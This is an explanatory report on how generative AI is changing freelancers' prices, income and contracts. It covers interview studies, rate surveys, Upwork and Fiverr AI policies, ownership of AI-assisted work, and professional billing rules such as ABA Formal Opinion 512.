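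A former graphic designer said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5. He said people now charge $1 to $3, and he blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template tools such as Canva. A freelance social media marketer said that when she asks clients why they offer less than her price, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." As in the bargaining example, this argument can lower the price even if the client is wrong.

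Hasan calls the overall pattern the adoption bind. Each freelancer takes up AI to avoid being replaced by it, but rivals and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and the market pays less for it. Freelancers can't solve this by refusing to use AI, because their rivals would still be faster.

Lower prices don't always leave freelancers worse off. Suppose a designer used to spend two hours on a $5 logo, earning $2.50 an hour, and now spends 15 minutes on a $2 logo, earning $8 an hour. The designer earns more per hour but needs two and a half times as many orders to earn the same income. Whether freelancers end up poorer therefore depends on how many orders they get, and the interviews include no figures on that.

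Thirty interviews can show that clients use AI as a bargaining argument and how they do it, but not how often. Only three participants described pressure on prices, and four described changed client expectations. Hasan found the 30 through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Even in a random sample, three out of 30 would be consistent with anything from about 2% to 27% of Bangladeshi freelancers facing pressure on prices. He also heard only the freelancers' account of what clients said.

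Hasan acknowledges that he inferred the link between the two halves of the bind, since no participant said that using AI had lowered their own prices. He suggests testing it by tracking the price of the same type of task over time and the share of jobs that go to new accounts. The actual hourly rates that Siddiq and Zhang collected from Upwork contracts could provide some of the data for the price test.

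### Unpaid learning and cheaper checking

Freelancers have to keep learning to stay ahead of beginners, and clients don't pay for that time. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 71 freelancers recruited on Upwork and interviews with 20 of them. Nearly half of those surveyed spent two to five hours a week learning new skills, and about a quarter spent more than six. A freelancer who bills 30 hours a week at $40 and studies for four more earns $1,200 for 34 hours, or about $35 an hour. Counting study time makes the comparison with an employee's wage fairer, because employees often learn on paid time.

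When the freelancers described in their own words how AI had affected their work, they most often mentioned more competition (33 mentions), followed by learning (30) and faster work (29). Thirteen mentions were about clients expecting faster and cheaper work because of AI. Imteyaz and colleagues accepted only people who already used AI to learn, so their sample probably leaves out the freelancers who dislike AI most.

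The interviews also revealed a problem that Imteyaz and colleagues call invisible competencies. A freelancer who learns web scraping from a chatbot may be able to do the work but has no proof of the skill to show clients, who now trust cover letters less than they once did. About a third of those surveyed got professional certifications, partly for this reason. Some were reluctant to share what they had learned with people who might bid against them.

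Some of the remaining work is correcting what AI produces. One of Hasan's participants said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that this shift hurts freelancers because clients pay less for corrections than they used to pay for original work, and because a writer who spends the day fixing machine drafts gets less practice at writing.

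Translators went through this earlier, when agencies began sending them machine translations to correct for less per word. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour by translating 400 words at $0.10 each. If correcting pays 40% less per word, the translator must correct 667 words an hour to earn the same. If a draft has so many errors that fixing it takes as long as translating from scratch, the translator earns $24 an hour. Rajpal points out that a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than a new translation, because the translator first has to notice the mistake.

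In a short position paper that draws on an unfinished interview study, Rajpal predicts that AI agents will take over the correcting too, leaving people who specialized in it with neither their old skill nor a new one. The account of the stuck software projects suggests a different outcome for some fields, since repairing a half-built application can take more expertise than building a simple one. Pay for such work probably depends on whether the client can see how hard it is. A client can tell that something is wrong when an application crashes, but may think a smooth, inaccurate translation needs only a quick read.

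### Surveys of rates and income

Larger surveys have asked freelancers about their prices, but there seems to be no independent count of how many have stopped billing by the hour because of AI, or how many have had clients cite AI when asking for a discount. Upwork could count the first group from its own records, which include the type of every contract.

The best-known survey comes from Upwork, which earns money when people freelance. For its Future Workforce Index 2026, the company surveyed 2,400 skilled US workers in March and April 2026 and found that 38% freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. Among full-time employees, the share considering freelancing rose from 36% to 58%. Upwork gives a margin of error of 2%, but that covers only random sampling error. A ten-point jump in one year is large enough to suspect that the two samples differed or that respondents understood the question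 differently.

The index is a poor guide to whether AI has hurt freelancers' incomes, because it includes only people who earn more than a minimum amount. A translator whose earnings fell below it in 2025 would have dropped out of the survey population. The published results include hourly earnings, but nothing on contract types or requests for discounts. According to platform data in the same report, the volume of AI-assisted work in established professions, such as accounting or law, grew by 72% while earnings rose by 22%. Upwork doesn't explain whether those earnings are per contract, per hour or in total, so the increase doesn't show that clients paid more for the same work.

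German-speaking freelancers were less optimistic. According to the blog 9am.works (2026), the Freelancer-Kompass 2026 surveyed 5,412 of them between November 2025 and February 2026, and 62% said they would not raise their hourly rate in 2026, while 9% planned to cut it. As reasons, 61% named a lack of orders and 31% strong competition. Their average rate fell from €104 to €103 in a year, after rising in every previous edition of the survey. 9am.works also reports that about a quarter of freelancers did raise their rates.

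Income fell much further than rates. In another article on the same survey, 9am.works reports that average monthly income from projects dropped 21%, from €8,432 to €6,653. If freelancers had billed all of it at the average hourly rate, their paid hours would have fallen from about 81 a month to 65. A freelancer can therefore lose a fifth of their income without lowering their rate, which a survey of rates alone wouldn't show. 9am.works attributes the shortage of orders more to a weak market than to AI, but the survey data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

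In the United States, the Editorial Freelancers Association surveyed more than 1,100 people between November 2025 and January 2026. Tools for Humans' *Why Your Freelance Rates Just Shifted* (2026) reports that median hourly rates for specialist work held steady or rose. These rates may not reflect lost work, because editors who had left the trade would not have answered, and those who stayed may have fewer hours to bill.

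### AI rules on Upwork and Fiverr

Platforms let freelancers and clients set prices but have some rules on AI. Both large platforms allow freelancers to use AI tools and make the client responsible for objecting.

| | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| May freelancers use AI? | Yes, unless the client expressly restricts it | Yes, in every category, but they may not deliver generic, unedited output |
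| Must they tell the client? | Upwork recommends it | Only if the client asks for work without AI |
| What if they ignore the client's ban? | It counts as misrepresentation | Fiverr can cancel the order, refund the client and suspend the account for good |

Upwork's AI rules date from its *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023). According to Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that studies working conditions, Upwork added in September 2025 that freelancers must not pass off AI-generated content as their own original work, particularly where the client has banned AI. An unofficial copy of an undated Upwork help article, *Ethics of AI on Upwork*, has a stricter rule that freelancers should always disclose AI use, but it is weaker evidence than the terms. Hwang and colleagues describe Upwork as still having no formal, platform-wide guideline in 2025, so even people who study the subject can miss the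 rules in its terms.

Under Fiverr's guidelines, a client who doesn't want AI used has to say so before ordering or immediately afterwards. In a dispute, Fiverr considers whether the client made this clear, whether the work is accurate and fits the request, and whether it shows the freelancer's own effort. A client who never mentioned AI and discovers after delivery that the freelancer used it therefore has a weak case if the work is good, but so does a freelancer who lied about using it.

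Vague client instructions about AI cause trouble because so much depends on them. Hwang and colleagues found many such instructions in clients' policies, such as "using AI with common sense" or bans on undefined "sensitive topics". They recommend listing permitted and forbidden uses side by side. For a translation, a client might allow AI for checking grammar and terms, forbid a machine-translated first draft, and ask the translator not to paste the text into a public chatbot.

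Upwork's July 2026 terms for connecting AI agents require a disclosure on every message an agent writes, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Agents may read data and draft messages but not sign contracts or move money, and the user remains responsible for whatever the agent does. So a client will see that an agent wrote a translator's message, but not necessarily that a language model drafted the translation.

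No rule on either platform deals directly with the hours AI saves. Upwork's protection for hourly pay excludes idle segments and requires "adequate and fair activity levels", which fits typing better than supervising an agent. If an agent writes code for 40 minutes of an hour while the programmer waits, four of the six ten-minute segments could count as idle, leaving only $20 of a $60 hourly rate protected in a dispute. If the client objects to the hours, Upwork pauses the contract, and the programmer has three days to respond. This gives people who work mainly through agents a reason to prefer fixed prices, separate from the question of who keeps the savings from AI.

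### Who owns AI-assisted work

Upwork's optional contract terms give the client ownership of the work once the freelancer has received full payment, according to *Upwork's Terms* (2023), a lawyer's blog post on Terms.Law. An older copy of Fiverr's terms, included in documentation from the software company Splunk, gave buyers all rights unless the seller's page stated otherwise. Outside the platforms, ownership depends on the contract. New York City (2025) offers freelancers a model contract with an optional clause that gives the client ownership, the copyright or only a license on final payment.

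A contract can only transfer rights that exist. US copyright law requires a human author, so a logo generated straight from a prompt may have no copyright to pass on. The client would get the file but might not be able to use copyright to stop a competitor from copying it. Trademark law may still protect a logo in use. If a designer redrew and combined generated images, the client would probably own rights in the designer's contribution. A client who plans to build a brand on the work therefore has a reason to ask how the freelancer made it.

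Freelancers carry most of the risk that AI output copies someone else's work. Fiverr's *Community Standards* require them to hold the necessary rights to what they deliver and forbid selling the same AI-generated content to several clients. If the content infringes someone's rights, Fiverr removes it and may suspend the freelancer's account permanently.

From January 5, 2026, Upwork's terms allow it to train its AI models on what users create on the site, including finished work, code and messages, according to Terms.Law's *Upwork's New AI & Data Rules* (2025). Owning a translation therefore doesn't by itself keep it out of Upwork's training data.

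### Lawyers and the time AI saves

Lawyers, unlike most freelancers, have professional rules on what they may charge. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organization, applied these rules to AI in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512. The main rule, quoted in a critique published by Thomson Reuters, is that lawyers who bill by the hour "must bill for their actual time". A lawyer who spends 15 minutes getting an AI tool to draft a court document may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, lawyers may also pass on the cost of the AI tool but may not normally add a markup.

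The rules on flat fees are less settled. McGuireWoods reads the opinion to mean that a lawyer may be unable to charge the usual flat fee if AI saved much of the time. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour takes five hours to draft a contract by hand and one hour with AI, including checking.

| How the lawyer charges | Hours worked | Fee | Fee per hour worked | Under Opinion 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
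| By the hour, no AI | 5 | $1,500 | $300 | Allowed |
| By the hour, with AI, actual time | 1 | $300 | $300 | Allowed |
| By the hour, with AI, but billing 5 hours | 1 | $1,500 | $1,500 | Forbidden |
| Flat fee, with AI | 1 | $1,500 | $1,500 | Possibly unreasonable |

The client pays the same amount in the last two rows. In the third, the lawyer has lied about the hours, while in the fourth the client agreed to the price and the only question is whether it is fair.

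Virginia took a different view of fairness. On November 24, 2025, its Supreme Court approved the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), on reasonable fees and generative AI. Bays, in *Virginia's New Ethics Guidance*, summarizes the opinion's position as "less time does not automatically mean less value." This gives a Virginia lawyer a better argument for the $1,500 flat fee, but Bays notes that the opinion applies only to lawyers in that state. The ABA's opinion doesn't bind lawyers, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, but state authorities can follow it when they interpret their own rules.

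Neither opinion binds freelance translators, designers or programmers. Freelance lawyers remain subject to their profession's rules, but most freelance knowledge workers have no licensing body that could discipline them. Translators' associations publish guidance on rates, according to Rajpal, but the guidance is not binding.

A client on an hourly contract has agreed to pay for recorded hours, so a programmer who works five hours and bills ten breaks the contract and deceives the client, whether or not an ethics opinion applies. Freelancers have more freedom than lawyers when they charge a fixed price. No professional body can tell the programmer that $600 is too much for a booking page that took five hours. A client who agreed to that price generally can't reopen it because the work went quickly, but can offer less next time.

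### Fees in law, accounting and architecture

Professional firms have been publicly rethinking their fees, and freelancers often hear that they should copy these firms. In an opinion article, Dosani, the founding partner of a London law firm, asks whether the fee should fall when a task that took ten hours now takes one. He expects more fixed fees, subscriptions and fees based on results. But English courts still look at time spent when they decide how much of the winner's legal costs the loser has to pay, so litigation lawyers have to keep recording hours however they charge.

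Accountants face the same choice. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026), a partner at the accounting firm RSM describes tax reports that usually take 20 hours and could take 10 with AI. He asks whether the saving should be "all margin for me" or a price cut for the client. At the median US billing rate of $170 an hour, a client would pay $3,400 for 20 hours and $1,700 for 10. RSM expects to cut prices in some areas and not in others.

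So far accountants seem to have talked about leaving hourly billing more than they have done it. A 2025 survey of more than 1,000 firms by their professional association found a median rate of $170, up nearly 7% in two years, which is not much more than inflation. One firm in the Bloomberg Government article had moved several dozen new clients to value-based fees as a pilot. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), in *Firms Plan Fee Increases in 2026 as Value Pricing Accelerates*, reports that many more firms are moving away from hourly billing and that 80% planned to raise prices, most commonly because of rising costs. However, the 219 firms surveyed were all customers of Ignition, a software company, and may not be typical.

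In architecture and engineering, some of the pressure comes from clients. The American Institute of Architects article *Will AI change billing forever?* reports that Troy Rudd, an executive at the engineering firm AECOM, told investors that clients were increasingly asking to replace cost-plus contracts with something closer to a fixed fee. This is a little surprising, because clients on cost-plus contracts already get most of the benefit when work takes fewer hours. They may want certainty about the total cost, or expect the fixed fee to be lower from the start. Rudd also had a reason to present the change to investors as good news.

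The AIA article also contains a warning for freelancers. Larger firms can invest in AI sooner, submit more designs and keep the margin from a flat fee, while a small firm that quotes a flat fee takes on the whole risk of a redesign. Large firms can spread the loss from one bad estimate over hundreds of projects, but for a freelancer, the smallest kind of firm, it may use up a month's income.

Other differences between professional firms and freelancers matter more. Firms such as RSM, which plans to invest $1 billion in AI over three years, can argue that they need higher margins to pay for the technology. A freelancer with an ordinary monthly subscription would struggle to make that argument. Many audits and building plans also require a licensed professional's signature, so a client can't hand that work entirely to a chatbot, as they could with a freelance copywriter's work.

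### Charging for value when the client knows the work is quick

Advice to "charge for value" usually means asking for a value-based fee without discussing hours. 9am.works recommends that freelancers name a precise figure early, tie it to documented extra value, and offer to do less work instead of giving a discount. It bases this on the quarter of freelancers who raised their rates. They may have had loyal clients or rare skills, and the method might fail for freelancers without them.

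As in the booking page example, the client's own cost of using AI limits such a fee, as do bids from other freelancers with the same tools. Even law firms have trouble charging more than the market price. In its 2026 report on rates, Thomson Reuters found that firms generally collect about the same hourly rate after discounts, whatever their strategy.

Some clients will also reject the argument that only the result matters. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, people paid designers and writers less for using AI even when the work was equally good. A freelancer who makes this argument may lose the client even if it is economically sound.

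The advice is more useful in fields where clients rarely do the work themselves. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* compares more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork.

| Type of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork job posts |
|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

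In 43 of 63 fields, either ChatGPT use was relatively high and the field's share of Upwork posts fell, or use was relatively low and the share rose. The other 20 fields didn't fit this pattern, so it is only a rough guide. Many of the ChatGPT conversations were also personal, from people who may never have hired a freelancer. But a video editor probably has more room to charge for value than a copywriter, at least until video tools become as easy to use as a chatbot.

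The suggestion to reduce the work rather than the price needs changing for AI-assisted jobs. Suppose a client offers $450 for the $600 booking page, which now takes five hours. Dropping a feature that an agent builds in ten minutes saves the programmer almost no time and gives the client a worse page. The programmer could instead keep the price at $600 and add something the client wants, such as a Spanish version that takes one more hour. That pays $100 an hour, compared with $90 for accepting the discount, and it pays better as long as the extra work takes less than about an hour and 40 minutes. For the client to agree, the addition has to be worth at least $150 to them.

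This is consistent with AI-related postings on Upwork, which have larger budgets but nearly unchanged hourly rates. But the method stops helping if clients come to expect the extras for free, because the added work then brings the $600 job back up to ten hours.

Freelancers can also sell some of the responsibility that licensed professionals sell. Suppose the programmer promises to repair any serious fault in the booking page for free. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that takes four hours to fix, the promise costs the programmer about $12 on average at $60 an hour. Hiring someone else to fix it would cost the client $600, or $30 on average, so the client should be willing to pay up to $30 more for the page. The promise is worth that much only if the client believes the programmer will still be around to keep it, which is easier to believe of someone with a long record than of a newcomer.
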